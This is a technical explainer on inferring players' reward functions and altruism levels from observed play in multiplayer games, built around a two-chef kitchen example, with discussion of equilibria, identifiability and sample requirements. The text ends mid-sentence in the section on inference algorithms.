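# Inferring players' reward preferences from their behaviour in multiplayer games

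## What it means to infer a player's reward from play

Inferring a player's reward from play means using a record of what the players in a game did to work out what each of them wanted. Game theory mostly takes the players' wants as given and predicts their moves. The inverse problem is harder to settle because several different wants can lead to the same move.

In a cooking game, two chefs share a kitchen to make onion soup, and one passes the other an onion. The chef who passes it may care how well the partner does, but may also just enjoy passing things, expect a favour back, or have pressed the wrong key. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, test their method in a small kitchen of this kind and warn that helping, harming and manipulating can look alike to an observer.

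The chef's past play looks the same whether they were trading favours or care about their partners. When paired with a newcomer who never returns favours, a chef who was trading favours will stop passing, but one who cares about partners will carry on.

### The game and its players

Researchers model such situations as a Markov game, which is played over time, with the players' joint actions deciding the next state and each player collecting rewards. A state is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next, such as where the chefs stand, what they carry and what is in the pot. Even the small kitchen used by Villin and Dimitrakakis has 3,420 states. Each chef there has five actions, four for moving and one for handling whatever is in front of them.

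A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions. It is written $\pi_i(a \mid s)$, the probability that player $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $R_i$ is a number for each situation and action that says how much player $i$ values it. The model assumes that each player seeks a high total, with later rewards counting for less. That total is the discounted value:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

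Here $s_t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ are the state and the players' joint action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward five steps away counts for $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, of the same reward now. This is where an expected favour enters the model. If passing an onion now leads the partner to hand over a clean plate five steps later, the plate adds 0.59 of its worth to the value of passing, and a chef with no interest in the partner at all has a reason to pass. (The state has to carry some trace of the pass for this to work, since a policy of this form looks only at the present state.)

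### Equilibrium, with and without mistakes

The value of passing depends on what the partner does with the onion, so no player's policy is good or bad taken alone. Game theorists therefore look for policies that fit together. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies $\pi^*$ in which no player can gain by changing only their own:

$$V_i^{\pi^*}(s) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i,\, \pi^*_{-i})}(s) \quad \text{for every player } i, \text{ state } s \text{ and alternative policy } \pi_i,$$

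where $-i$ stands for everyone except player $i$.

Players in a Nash equilibrium never choose an action when another would be better for them, but people often do. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason why inference methods built on Nash equilibrium may not work well for irrational or computationally limited players. If a chef drops an onion on the floor even once, a method that strictly assumes Nash equilibrium has to infer a reward function under which dropping it was as good as anything else the chef could have done.

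Economists had already worked out an alternative. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, let players choose according to the relative expected payoffs of their options, and let them assume that everybody else chooses in the same way. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of policies that is consistent with itself under this rule. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the change as replacing sharp best responses with smoothed ones. In the usual version the smoothing is a softmax:

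$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \bar{Q}_i(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, \bar{Q}_i(s,a')\big)}$$

$\bar{Q}_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that player $i$ can expect from taking action $a$ now, averaged over what the others may do, if everyone follows their policies from then on. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the player favours better actions. If passing the onion is worth 1, keeping it is worth 0 and $\beta = 2$, the chef passes with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1) \approx 0.88$ and keeps the onion about one time in eight, which an observer can treat as a mistake. The probability of passing rises from one half at $\beta = 0$ to more than 0.99 at $\beta = 5$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

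Notation varies between papers. Some use the temperature $\tau = 1/\beta$, so a high $\tau$ means noisy play. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EvoQRE*, a paper on simulated road traffic, write $\lambda$ for the rationality parameter, as do Yu and colleagues, but Villin and Dimitrakakis use $\lambda$ for the weight a player puts on other people's rewards. The definitions also differ. Villin and Dimitrakakis add a bonus to the value at every step, equal to $1/\beta$ times the entropy of the player's policy, which favours spreading choices out. Pham and colleagues define the equilibrium on plain discounted reward. The two versions agree in a single-move game but can differ over many steps, so the same record of play may yield somewhat different rewards depending on which one a researcher assumes.

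### One player first

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program knows or receives its rewards and learns a policy that collects them. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy, or more often a set of demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions), and looks for the rewards. This requires assuming that the behaviour roughly maximises some reward.

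Suppose a game has a single player, a cook who always chops before boiling. If chopping first is the cook's best action, its value must be at least as high as that of every alternative. Each comparison gives a linear inequality that the unknown reward function must satisfy, and the candidates are the reward functions that satisfy the inequalities from all states. At least one candidate always exists, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good. Researchers either keep the whole set of candidates or add a rule for choosing one.

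### What changes when others are playing

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) point out in *Computational Rationalization* that a player among others cannot simply maximise reward but has to speculate about how the others will act. Suppose the effort of passing an onion lowers a chef's reward by 0.2, the chef gains 1 if the partner turns the onion into soup, and keeping it is worth 0. With a partner who cooks nine times in ten, passing is worth 0.7, and a chef with $\beta = 2$ passes about 80% of the time. With a partner who cooks one time in ten, passing is worth $-0.1$, and the same chef passes 45% of the time. The chef wants the same things in both cases, but an observer who left the partner out of the model would conclude that the chef likes passing less in the second.

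One remedy is to treat the partner as part of the chef's environment. If the partner's policy is fixed and known, the chef faces a one-player problem, and one-player methods apply. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues) splits a game of N players into N such problems, but finds that rewards learned naively in this way tend to produce undesirable behaviour when the players change. The partner's policy also often changes during learning. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) lists this instability as one reason why learned rewards drift further from the true objectives when several agents act at once.

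Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe a second obstacle that does not arise with a lone cook, which is that a game can have several equilibria. Suppose two chefs walk towards each other in a narrow aisle, and each steps to the left or to the right. If both step to their own left or both to their own right, they pass and each scores 1; otherwise they collide and each scores 0. This game has three Nash equilibria: both chefs always step left, both always step right, or each tosses a coin. The same reward function is compatible with all three, so someone who knows the chefs' rewards exactly still cannot predict which side they will take.

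Adding noise does not always leave a single equilibrium. In the aisle, the coin toss is the only QRE for $\beta$ up to 2, but at $\beta = 4$ there are three, in which both chefs step left with probability 0.02, 0.5 or 0.98. This is a counterexample to Villin and Dimitrakakis's statement that QREs, unlike Nash equilibria, are unique for a given reward function. Pham and colleagues prove only that at least one QRE exists. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves uniqueness for a class of zero-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always cancel out. The proof takes two supposed equilibria and shows that the distance between them equals a sum of payoff terms, which is zero in such games. The terms do not cancel in the aisle, where the chefs win and lose together. A footnote in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability*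 (2021) describes the conditions for uniqueness as not yet fully studied. McKelvey and Palfrey do get a single answer in almost all games, but they do so by following the equilibrium as the noise shrinks to zero, which selects one of the game's Nash equilibria.

The overstatement matters most when a method predicts play from a candidate reward, because the method then has to choose an equilibrium. When a method infers a reward from recorded play, the players have already made that choice.

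### A weight on other people's rewards

So far a chef's reward has been a single number, which mixes what the chef gets out of cooking with what the chef feels about the partner. Villin and Dimitrakakis separate the two. They give each player an intrinsic reward $r_i$, which concerns only that player's own outcomes, and an altruism level $\lambda_i$. The reward that player $i$ pursues in a group $g$ of $n$ players is then

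$$R_i^{g}(s,\mathbf{a}) = r_i(s,a_i) + \lambda_i\, \bar{r}_{-i}(s,\mathbf{a}), \qquad \text{where } \bar{r}_{-i}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \in g,\; j \ne i} r_j(s,a_j),$$

that is, the player's own intrinsic reward plus $\lambda_i$ times the average intrinsic reward of the others. A group is a particular set of players who play together, and the same player may turn up in several groups.

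At $\lambda = 0$ the player is selfish and ignores the others' rewards. At $\lambda = 1$ the others' average reward counts as much as the player's own. At $\lambda = -1$ the player values an average loss of one unit to the others as much as a personal gain of one unit. $\lambda$ has no natural upper or lower limit. Because the others' rewards are averaged, a player with $\lambda = 1$ in a group of four gives each of the other three a third of the weight given to the player's own reward. Two familiar kinds of game are special cases. The game is zero-sum if everyone has $\lambda = -1$, and all players pursue the same total reward if everyone has $\lambda = n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of players.

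Each possible explanation of the chef's behaviour now corresponds to part of the model. Caring about the partner is a positive $\lambda$, and enjoying the act is a term in $r_i$. Expecting a favour is represented through the partner's policy and the discount factor, and a slip through $\beta$. The same behaviour can still fit more than one explanation. A chef who passes 88% of the time at $\beta = 2$ may be selfish and gain 1 by passing, or may have $\lambda = 1$ and gain nothing while the partner gains 1.

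The formula assumes that the players know each other's intrinsic rewards, which Villin and Dimitrakakis defend as reasonable among people familiar with one another. It also gives each player the same altruism level toward everyone, so it cannot represent a chef who passes onions to a friend and blocks a rival's way to the pot. Villin and Dimitrakakis present this single level as a simplification that later work could relax.

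### Where the problem came from and who wants it solved

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal for one decision-maker, and proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to several agents. Their agents were four simulated traffic signals under a central controller that maximised a weighted sum of the signals' rewards, so the agents did not need to outguess each other. Waugh and colleagues (2011) addressed strategic behaviour in single-move games. They required that players have no more to gain by deviating from the predicted play than from the observed play, whatever their true preferences. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game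 Theory*, showed that for many common kinds of game a computer can efficiently find payoffs that fit an observed equilibrium, provided the structure of the game is known. Finding the structure as well is in general intractable. More recent work, such as Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, returns to the whole set of candidates, called the feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be an equilibrium.

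Some people want to infer rewards to explain behaviour. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest that social scientists should check whether any payoffs fit their data. If none do, the model of the game or the assumption that people play it in equilibrium is wrong.

Others want to predict what people will do under new rules. If a city closes a road, a program that has only copied drivers' old routes has no basis for predicting their new ones. It can work them out if it has inferred how drivers weigh time against distance. The same reasoning applies to an auction house considering a new format, and Barbara and colleagues list auctions, pricing and security among the applications.

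The third use is building AI partners that serve what people want. Yu and colleagues point out that writing reward functions by hand gets harder with every agent added, since each may have different goals. Copying human behaviour is a poor substitute when the humans are behaving badly. Villin and Dimitrakakis imagine a kitchen whose staff are on bad terms and get in each other's way. An AI chef that imitated them would obstruct them too. If it instead knew what each of them wanted from the work itself, it could pursue that, and its designer could choose how altruistic to make it.

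### What a claim of success can rest on

Researchers call a reward identifiable if perfect knowledge of the players' policies would determine it, up to a stated ambiguity. A theorem can establish whether a reward is identifiable for players who behave as the theorem assumes, but not whether any players behave that way.

The true reward is known only in simulation. The experimenter writes a reward function for each simulated player, computes policies from it, records the play and hides the reward from the inference method. The distance between this ground-truth reward and the inferred one is the recovery error. To make the error interpretable, Villin and Dimitrakakis scale it so that 1 is the error expected from random guessing. Not every simulation allows this check. Natarajan and colleagues controlled their traffic signals with hand-written rules of the form "if this queue is long, turn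 this light green". Because these rules were not derived from a reward function, they could only measure how often the learned policy agreed with the rules and how well the traffic flowed. Even where a true reward exists, the simulated players often follow the same softmax that the inference method assumes, which makes the test easier than one with human players.

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payments, but these may not match what participants prefer. A participant in a cooking game may earn a coin per soup and still care more about not annoying a stranger. Many records from live games, roads and markets don't even include payments, so researchers can test an inferred reward only by its predictions. A wrong reward can still predict behaviour well as long as the partners and rules stay the same.

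## Theory: which preferences play can reveal

Knowing every player's policy exactly is not always enough to work out their rewards, because rewards can differ in several ways without changing play. Some of these differences matter a great deal once the partners or the rules change.

### One equilibrium fits many games

A reward of zero everywhere fits any Nash equilibrium, as Barbara and colleagues note, just as it fits anything a lone cook does. (Noisy play rules this reward out more easily. At any fixed $\beta$, a chef with zero reward would choose every action equally often, and a chef who passes the onion 88% of the time does not.)

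*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies the feasible reward set of a Markov game, which contains all the rewards under which the observed policies satisfy the Nash inequalities. These inequalities only compare what a player earns under its observed policy with what it could earn by changing that policy while everyone else keeps theirs. In a single-move game, they therefore put no limit on what a player would earn if its partner took an action that the partner never takes.

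In an earlier version of the paper, Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with a stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hunting a hare. An observer who sees both always hunt the stag learns only that neither would do better by being the only one to switch to the hare. This is true in all three games below. Each cell gives hunter 1's payoff, then hunter 2's.

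| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | True game | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Both hunters choosing the hare is also an equilibrium in the true game, but not in game A, where the stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Game B has two equilibria that the true game lacks, in which one hunter goes for the stag and the other for the hare. A designer who trained two robots on game B could end up with one robot hunting stag and the other hunting hare. In the true game, each would earn 0, and the one hunting hare could earn 3 by switching to the stag.

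Freihaut and Ramponi prove that in longer games the loss can be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, even when the observer knows the equilibrium and the game's dynamics perfectly. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that is about ten times a one-step loss. They also consider a stricter definition that admits only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the true game. However, the observer sees only one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general.

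Freihaut and Ramponi's preferred remedy is to observe noisy players. If hunters sometimes go after the hare by mistake, each has a reason to consider both of the other's possible choices, so their behaviour reveals information about more of the payoffs. In experiments on simple games, rewards recovered from this kind of noisy play, called a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), created no new pure equilibria and correlated better with the true rewards.

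Noise does not settle the matter, though, as a calculation on the stag hunt shows. With $\beta = 1$, both hunters in the true game choose the stag 94.1% of the time. Let $x$ be the advantage of the stag over the hare when the partner hunts the stag, and $y$ the same advantage when the partner hunts the hare. The softmax gives the observer one equation for each hunter:

$$0.941\,x + 0.059\,y = 2.76.$$

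The true values, $x = 3$ and $y = -1$, satisfy it, and games A and B no longer do. But $x = 2.7$ and $y = 3.75$ also satisfy it. With those payoffs, as in game A, the stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium.

### How much play it takes to find the set

In practice, an observer sees samples of play rather than the players' policies. Barbara and colleagues work out how many samples an observer needs to estimate the set of possible payoff tables in a single-move game for two players with $n$ actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. The observer sees only the actions. The estimate is accurate to within $\epsilon$ if every payoff table in either the true or the estimated set has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most $\epsilon$ in each entry.

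For players in an exact Nash equilibrium, no number of samples is enough in general to recover the feasible set, which is the set of preferences consistent with their play. Suppose one chef never salts the soup and another salts one soup in ten thousand. The first may dislike salting by any amount, but the second must be indifferent between salting and not salting. Their feasible sets are far apart, but about nine times in ten, a thousand soups from the second chef will include no salted one and so look the same as the first chef's.

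The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses at all has at least some minimum probability $\pi_{\min}$. The number of samples needed, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, is then of order

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)} + \frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of finding out which actions the players use. To have a 95% chance of seeing an action that a player takes 1% of the time, an observer needs 299 samples. The second is the cost of estimating the probabilities, and it quadruples when $\epsilon$ halves. A simple procedure achieves this rate: count how often the players take each action, and return every payoff table for which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

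Barbara and colleagues also allow for players who fall short of their best response by up to $\alpha$. Rare actions then harm the inference less, because a chef who salts one soup in ten thousand might be making a mistake that loses little reward. For small $\epsilon$, the number of samples needed is of order $(n + \log(1/\delta))/(\epsilon^2\alpha)$, so dividing $\alpha$ by ten requires ten times the data.

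Markov games are more demanding. For two noisy players with action sets $A$ and $B$, Freihaut and Ramponi show that a number of samples of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, |S|\,|A|\,|B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \epsilon^2\, \Delta_{\min}^4}$$

is sufficient, again up to logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\Delta_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that either player gives to any action, and $\epsilon$ is now how much a player could gain by deviating after training on the recovered reward. In the kitchen of Villin and Dimitrakakis, $|S|\,|A|\,|B|$ alone is 85,500, and each further player would multiply it by five. Halving $\Delta_{\min}$ multiplies the bound by 16. Players who rarely make mistakes are therefore expensive to learn from by this method, because the observer has to estimate how rare the mistakes are. The result also assumes that the observer can try out any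 joint action in any state at will, which nobody watching a real kitchen can do.

### Potential shaping

Unlimited data would still leave an ambiguity that arises from the way rewards add up over time. Taking logarithms in the softmax and rearranging gives

$$\bar{R}_i(s,a) = \tau \log \pi_i(a \mid s) + V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T_a(s' \mid s)\, V_i(s').$$

Here $\bar{R}_i(s,a)$ is player $i$'s expected reward at this step for taking action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over the other players' actions. $T_a(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ when player $i$ takes action $a$ and the others follow their observed policies. The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except $V_i$, the value of each state to player $i$. Any choice of $V_i$ gives a reward that fits the observed policy perfectly.

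Two rewards obtained in this way differ by potential shaping. Villin and Dimitrakakis write the difference for intrinsic rewards as

$$\tilde{r}_i(s,a_i) = r_i(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_{a_i}(s' \mid s)\, \phi(s') - \phi(s),$$

where the potential $\phi$ assigns any number to each state. Suppose $\phi$ is 1 when a chef is holding an onion and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The shaped reward then gives the chef an extra 0.9 for picking up an onion, takes away 0.1 for each step spent carrying it, and takes away 1 for putting it down. A chef who picks up an onion and puts it down at the next step gains $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. Carrying it for a step in between gives $0.9 - 0.09 - 0.81$, which is also 0. The chef has no reason to behave differently, so an observer cannot tell whether this chef loves picking up onions and hates letting go of them or has no feelings about onions at all.

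Villin and Dimitrakakis state that every potential $\phi$ leaves play unchanged when the observer knows the altruism levels. This is right for selfish players, but the proof does not account for the fact that a change to one chef's intrinsic reward also enters the total reward of any partner who cares about that chef. The change cancels out in the partner's reward only if the partner's actions cannot affect the next expected value of $\phi$. The onion example meets this condition as long as nobody else can take the onion out of the chef's hands. Other potentials can fail it, so play sometimes leaves less ambiguity about altruistic players' rewards than the proposition implies.

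### Scale

The softmax depends on rewards only through the ratio of reward to temperature, $\tau$. If a player picks action A 73.1% of the time and action B 26.9%, the natural logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies is 1. That fits a player with $\tau = 1$ to whom A is worth 1 more than B, and equally a more careless player with $\tau = 2$ to whom A is worth 2 more.

Two-player zero-sum games are the easiest place to see what an observer can recover in spite of this, because there the equations are linear. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, start from a known temperature. Let $Q(a,b)$ be the payoff to player 1, which player 2 loses, and let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the policies of players 1 and 2. Comparing each action with action 1 gives

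$$\sum_b \nu(b)\,\big[Q(a,b) - Q(1,b)\big] = \tau \log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)}, \qquad \sum_a \mu(a)\,\big[Q(a,1) - Q(a,b)\big] = \tau \log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)}.$$

If player 1 has $m$ actions and player 2 has $n$, their play gives $m + n - 2$ equations for $mn$ payoffs. For example, if a striker and a goalkeeper have three options each, there are four equations for nine payoffs.

Liao and colleagues close the gap by assuming that the payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $Q(a,b) = f(a,b)\cdot\theta$. For the penalty kick, one feature might be whether the goalkeeper dives the right way, and another whether the striker shoots down the middle. The equations then take the form $X\theta = \tau y$, where $X$ holds the average differences in features and $y$ the logarithms of the probability ratios. Play identifies the weights $\theta$ if and only if $X$ has rank $d$, meaning that no combination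 of features cancels out of every equation. This requires $d \le m + n - 2$, so the striker and goalkeeper can reveal at most four weights. A feature with the same value in every cell, such as the pleasure of taking part, drops out of all the differences, so play cannot reveal its weight.

When the rank condition fails, the weights that satisfy the equations form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional set, which Liao and colleagues cut off at an assumed maximum size. They construct a confidence set from the data that, according to the slides for their talk, *Inverse Game Theory with Entropy Regularization* (2025), covers all feasible weights with high probability even in this case. Since a zero-sum game has only one QRE at a given temperature, every reward in the exact feasible set predicts the same play in the observed game. These rewards could predict different play if the options changed,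 for example if a rule forbade shots down the middle.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, drop the assumption that the temperature is known. If the weights $\theta$ and the temperature $\tau$ solve $X\theta = \tau y$, then so do $k\theta$ and $k\tau$ for any positive $k$. The paper fixes the scale by assuming that $\theta$ has a known length, usually 1. Its method, Blind-IGT, estimates the ratio $\theta/\tau$ by least squares and then chooses $\tau$ so that $\theta$ has this length.

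This gives a single answer if $X$ has rank $d$, as before, and the players do not choose all their actions equally often. Uniform play makes $y$ zero, which gives no information about the temperature once $\theta$ is constrained to length 1. If every action also has at least some minimum probability, the errors in both $\theta$ and $\tau$ shrink in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of observed moves.

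The observer assumes the length of $\theta$, and more data will not correct a wrong assumption. Virk and colleagues consider a game in which the true length is 5 and the true temperature is 2. An observer who assumes a length of 1 will estimate a temperature of about 0.4, however much play they record. The estimated relative weights of the features will still be correct. Blind-IGT can therefore show that a striker cares twice as much about one feature as about another, but any comparison of how much two strikers care about scoring depends on the scales the observer assumed for them.

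### Rewards that depend on both players

Outside zero-sum games, each player has a separate reward function, so the partner's behaviour no longer provides equations for player $i$'s reward. The reward $R_i(s,a,b)$ has an entry for each combination of state and joint action, but player $i$'s policy supplies at most one condition for each combination of state and own action. Each chef in the kitchen therefore has 85,500 unknown rewards and at most 17,100 conditions. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that without further assumptions an observer can hope to identify only $\bar{R}_i(s,a)$, the reward averaged over the partner's behaviour. The stag hunters' equation likewise fixed only an average of $x$ and $y$, not their individual values.

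Such an average is of limited use because it changes when the partner changes. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore study rewards that are the sum of one term for each player's action, $R(s,a,b) = R_A(s,a) + R_B(s,b)$. They give conditions under which two suitably different games identify such a reward up to a constant.

Villin and Dimitrakakis's altruism model has this separable form, since each intrinsic reward depends on the state and one player's action. The chef's current action therefore does not affect the partner's current reward, so in a single-move game a caring chef and a selfish one would behave identically. Concern for the partner shows only in how the chef's actions change later states, for example by putting an onion within the partner's reach.

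### Changing the partner

An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to watch the same chef with different partners. The effort of passing an onion lowers the chef's reward by 1, and the resulting soup is worth 4 to the partner after discounting. Let $t$ be any pleasure the chef takes in passing things. Passing is then worth $t - 1 + 4\lambda$ to the chef, and keeping the onion is worth 0. If a chef who never makes mistakes passes the onion, then $\lambda$ is at least 0.25, the chef enjoys passing things, or both.

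Passing the onion is worth 1 to both a caring chef with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $t = 0$ and a selfish chef with $\lambda = 0$ and $t = 2$, so at $\beta = 2$ both pass 88% of the time. If each is then paired with a partner to whom the onion is worth nothing, passing is worth −1 to the caring chef, who now passes 12% of the time, while the selfish chef still passes 88% of the time. An observer who knows $\beta$ can convert each chef's two percentages back into values and subtract. The caring chef's value fell by 2 when the partner's gain fell by 4, so $\lambda = 0.5$, while the selfish chef's value did not fall, so $\lambda = 0$.

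In this illustration the observer already knew what the soup was worth to each partner. Villin and Dimitrakakis show how to do without that knowledge by also observing the partners in more than one group. Three chefs who work two to a shift form three pairs, and each chef appears in two of them. For groups of any size $n$, adding one player and observing three groups is enough for everyone to appear at least twice.

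The groups also have to differ enough. For player $i$ in groups $g$ and $g'$, let $T^{g}_{a}$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when $i$ takes action $a$ and the rest of group $g$ follow their policies. The condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma T^{g}_{a_1} & I - \gamma T^{g'}_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma T^{g}_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma T^{g'}_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

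The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for the value of each state in each group. Its rank cannot reach $2|S|$, because raising all the values in one group by a constant and lowering all those in the other by the same constant always cancels out. A rank of $2|S| - 1$ means that no other kind of change to the values cancels out. In the kitchen, the matrix would have 17,100 rows and 6,840 columns, so its rank would have to be 6,839.

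The published paper and the main text of the preprint both omit the $\gamma$ in the bottom right block of this matrix. This is a mistake, because the constants don't cancel without it. Villin and Dimitrakakis include it throughout the proof in the preprint's appendix.

If the observer knows the altruism levels and one player satisfies the condition, that player's intrinsic reward is identifiable up to a shift in each state, or up to a single constant if the player is selfish. If every player satisfies it, all the intrinsic rewards are identifiable up to a constant. The main theorem states that the same observations also identify every altruism level exactly, so in principle the observer does not need to know those levels in advance.

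### What the two-group result depends on

The theorem requires the partners to have intrinsic rewards, a condition its statement omits. Suppose chef 1 works with chefs 2 and 3, neither of whom has any intrinsic reward. Chef 2 helps because it likes to see others do well, and chef 3 gets in the way because it likes to see them fail. Because the two behave differently, chef 1's groups can satisfy the rank condition. But chef 1's altruism multiplies partner rewards that are always zero, so it has no effect on what chef 1 does, and no observer could identify it.

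The rank condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because it fails whenever the state includes something that changes in the same way with every partner. In a kitchen where only a chef's own actions determine what the chef is holding, the potential from the onion example gives the same shaped reward with every partner, so watching the chef with more partners would not remove the ambiguity. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition is difficult to check in practice and that observers cannot always choose the groups. Their Bayesian estimators therefore combine whatever groups are available with prior assumptions about the rewards.

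The requirement that an intrinsic reward depend only on the state and the player's own action matters for identification, although they describe it as harmless because any interaction between players can become part of the state. If the reward could depend on the joint action, potential shaping could use the true transition probabilities instead of an average over one partner's policy, and would then leave play unchanged in every group. Recording past joint actions in the state does not help either, since it creates new potentials that no partner can affect.

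The theorem also assumes a known $\beta$ that all players share. If the shared $\beta$ is unknown, the observer can still recover the altruism levels but not the scale of the intrinsic rewards, because doubling everyone's intrinsic reward and halving $\beta$ changes neither the play nor any $\lambda$. If each player has a separate unknown $\beta$, the observer cannot recover the altruism levels from a single pair either. Doubling the partner's intrinsic reward and altruism level while halving the partner's $\beta$ and the chef's $\lambda$ leaves both players' behaviour unchanged, so the observer cannot distinguish a chef with $\lambda = 0.5$ from one with $\lambda = 0.25$ whose partner's intrinsic reward is twice as large.

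The altruism model's assumption that players know one another's intrinsic rewards matters here too. A caring chef who has not yet noticed that the new partner has no use for onions will keep passing them, and will look like a chef who likes passing onions for its own sake. As the chef learns this, the policy changes, and the observer no longer has a single equilibrium from which to infer rewards.

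The assumption that a player has the same altruism level towards everyone also matters. Suppose a chef has $\lambda = 0.5$ towards a friend and $\lambda = 0$ towards a stranger, and soup is worth 4 to both. With the numbers used above, the chef passes 88% of the time to the friend and 12% of the time to the stranger. No single $\lambda$ fits both. An observer who assumed a single $\lambda$ and had a poor estimate of the stranger's reward might wrongly conclude that the stranger doesn't like soup.

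### When the equilibrium is not unique

Freihaut and Ramponi, like Villin and Dimitrakakis, say that a game with noise has only one equilibrium. Both pairs cite a 2021 paper on multi-agent competition by Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove. Virk and colleagues make the claim only for zero-sum games, where it holds. The claim fails for the two chefs in the narrow aisle, and the softmax equation shows why.

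If each chef steps left with probability $p$, stepping left earns $p$ on average and stepping right earns $1 - p$. A QRE therefore requires

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(2p - 1).$$

The equation always has a solution at $p = 0.5$, where the left side has slope 4 and the right side has slope $2\beta$. When $\beta > 2$, the right side is steeper there, so the two curves also cross on either side of 0.5. When $\beta = 4$, these crossings are at 0.02 and 0.98.

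Inferring rewards from observed policies does not require a unique equilibrium. Suppose the observer knows that $\beta = 4$ but not the payoff $w$ for passing safely. The equation becomes $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big) = 4w(2p-1)$, and both outer equilibria give $w = 1$. The linear equations for zero-sum games and the two-group comparison do not require a unique equilibrium either, because they take the observed policies as given.

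How much the observer learns can still depend on which equilibrium the players have settled on. At $p = 0.5$, both sides of the equation are zero, so any payoff fits. The same happens if an observer combines records from many pairs of chefs, where half the pairs keep left and half keep right. The average is 50%, so the observer can't infer the payoff, even though each pair's record would have revealed it.

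A method that predicts play from a candidate reward does need the equilibrium to be unique. If the chefs keep right and the program computes the equilibrium in which they keep left, it will assign each observed move a probability about 46 times too low, and may reject the true reward. One of Villin and Dimitrakakis's two estimators predicts play from a candidate reward in this way. The other starts from the observed policies and measures how far each is from a softmax response to the others, so it does not have to choose an equilibrium.

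Freihaut and Ramponi's argument that observing a QRE removes the problem of equilibrium selection also depends on the QRE being unique. In the aisle example, the argument holds only up to $\beta = 2$. Above that, two robots trained separately on the correct reward could learn different rules, one keeping to its left and the other to its right, and they would collide almost every time they met.

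## How the inference algorithms work

In a two-player zero-sum game whose rewards depend on known features, an observer can estimate the players' policies and then solve linear equations for the features' weights. Liao and colleagues do this for single-move games and Markov games, and their procedure works with different ways of estimating the policies, such as maximum likelihood. Most other games require a search. The direct method is to guess a reward for each player, compute the resulting equilibrium, compare it with the recorded play, adjust the guess and repeat. Fu and colleagues describe this as the standard approach. It is slow because even one equilibrium is hard to compute, and it may also find a different equilibrium from the one the players settled on. The algorithms below differ mainly in how far they avoid computing equilibria and in what they need instead.

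### One player at a time

Fu and colleagues' method, the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction, first estimates each player's policy from recorded behaviour, for instance by training a program to predict the player's action from the state (behavioural cloning). It then infers each player's rewards in turn with a one-player inverse method, holding the other players fixed to their estimated policies.

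For the one-player step, Fu and colleagues look for reward weights $\theta$ that solve

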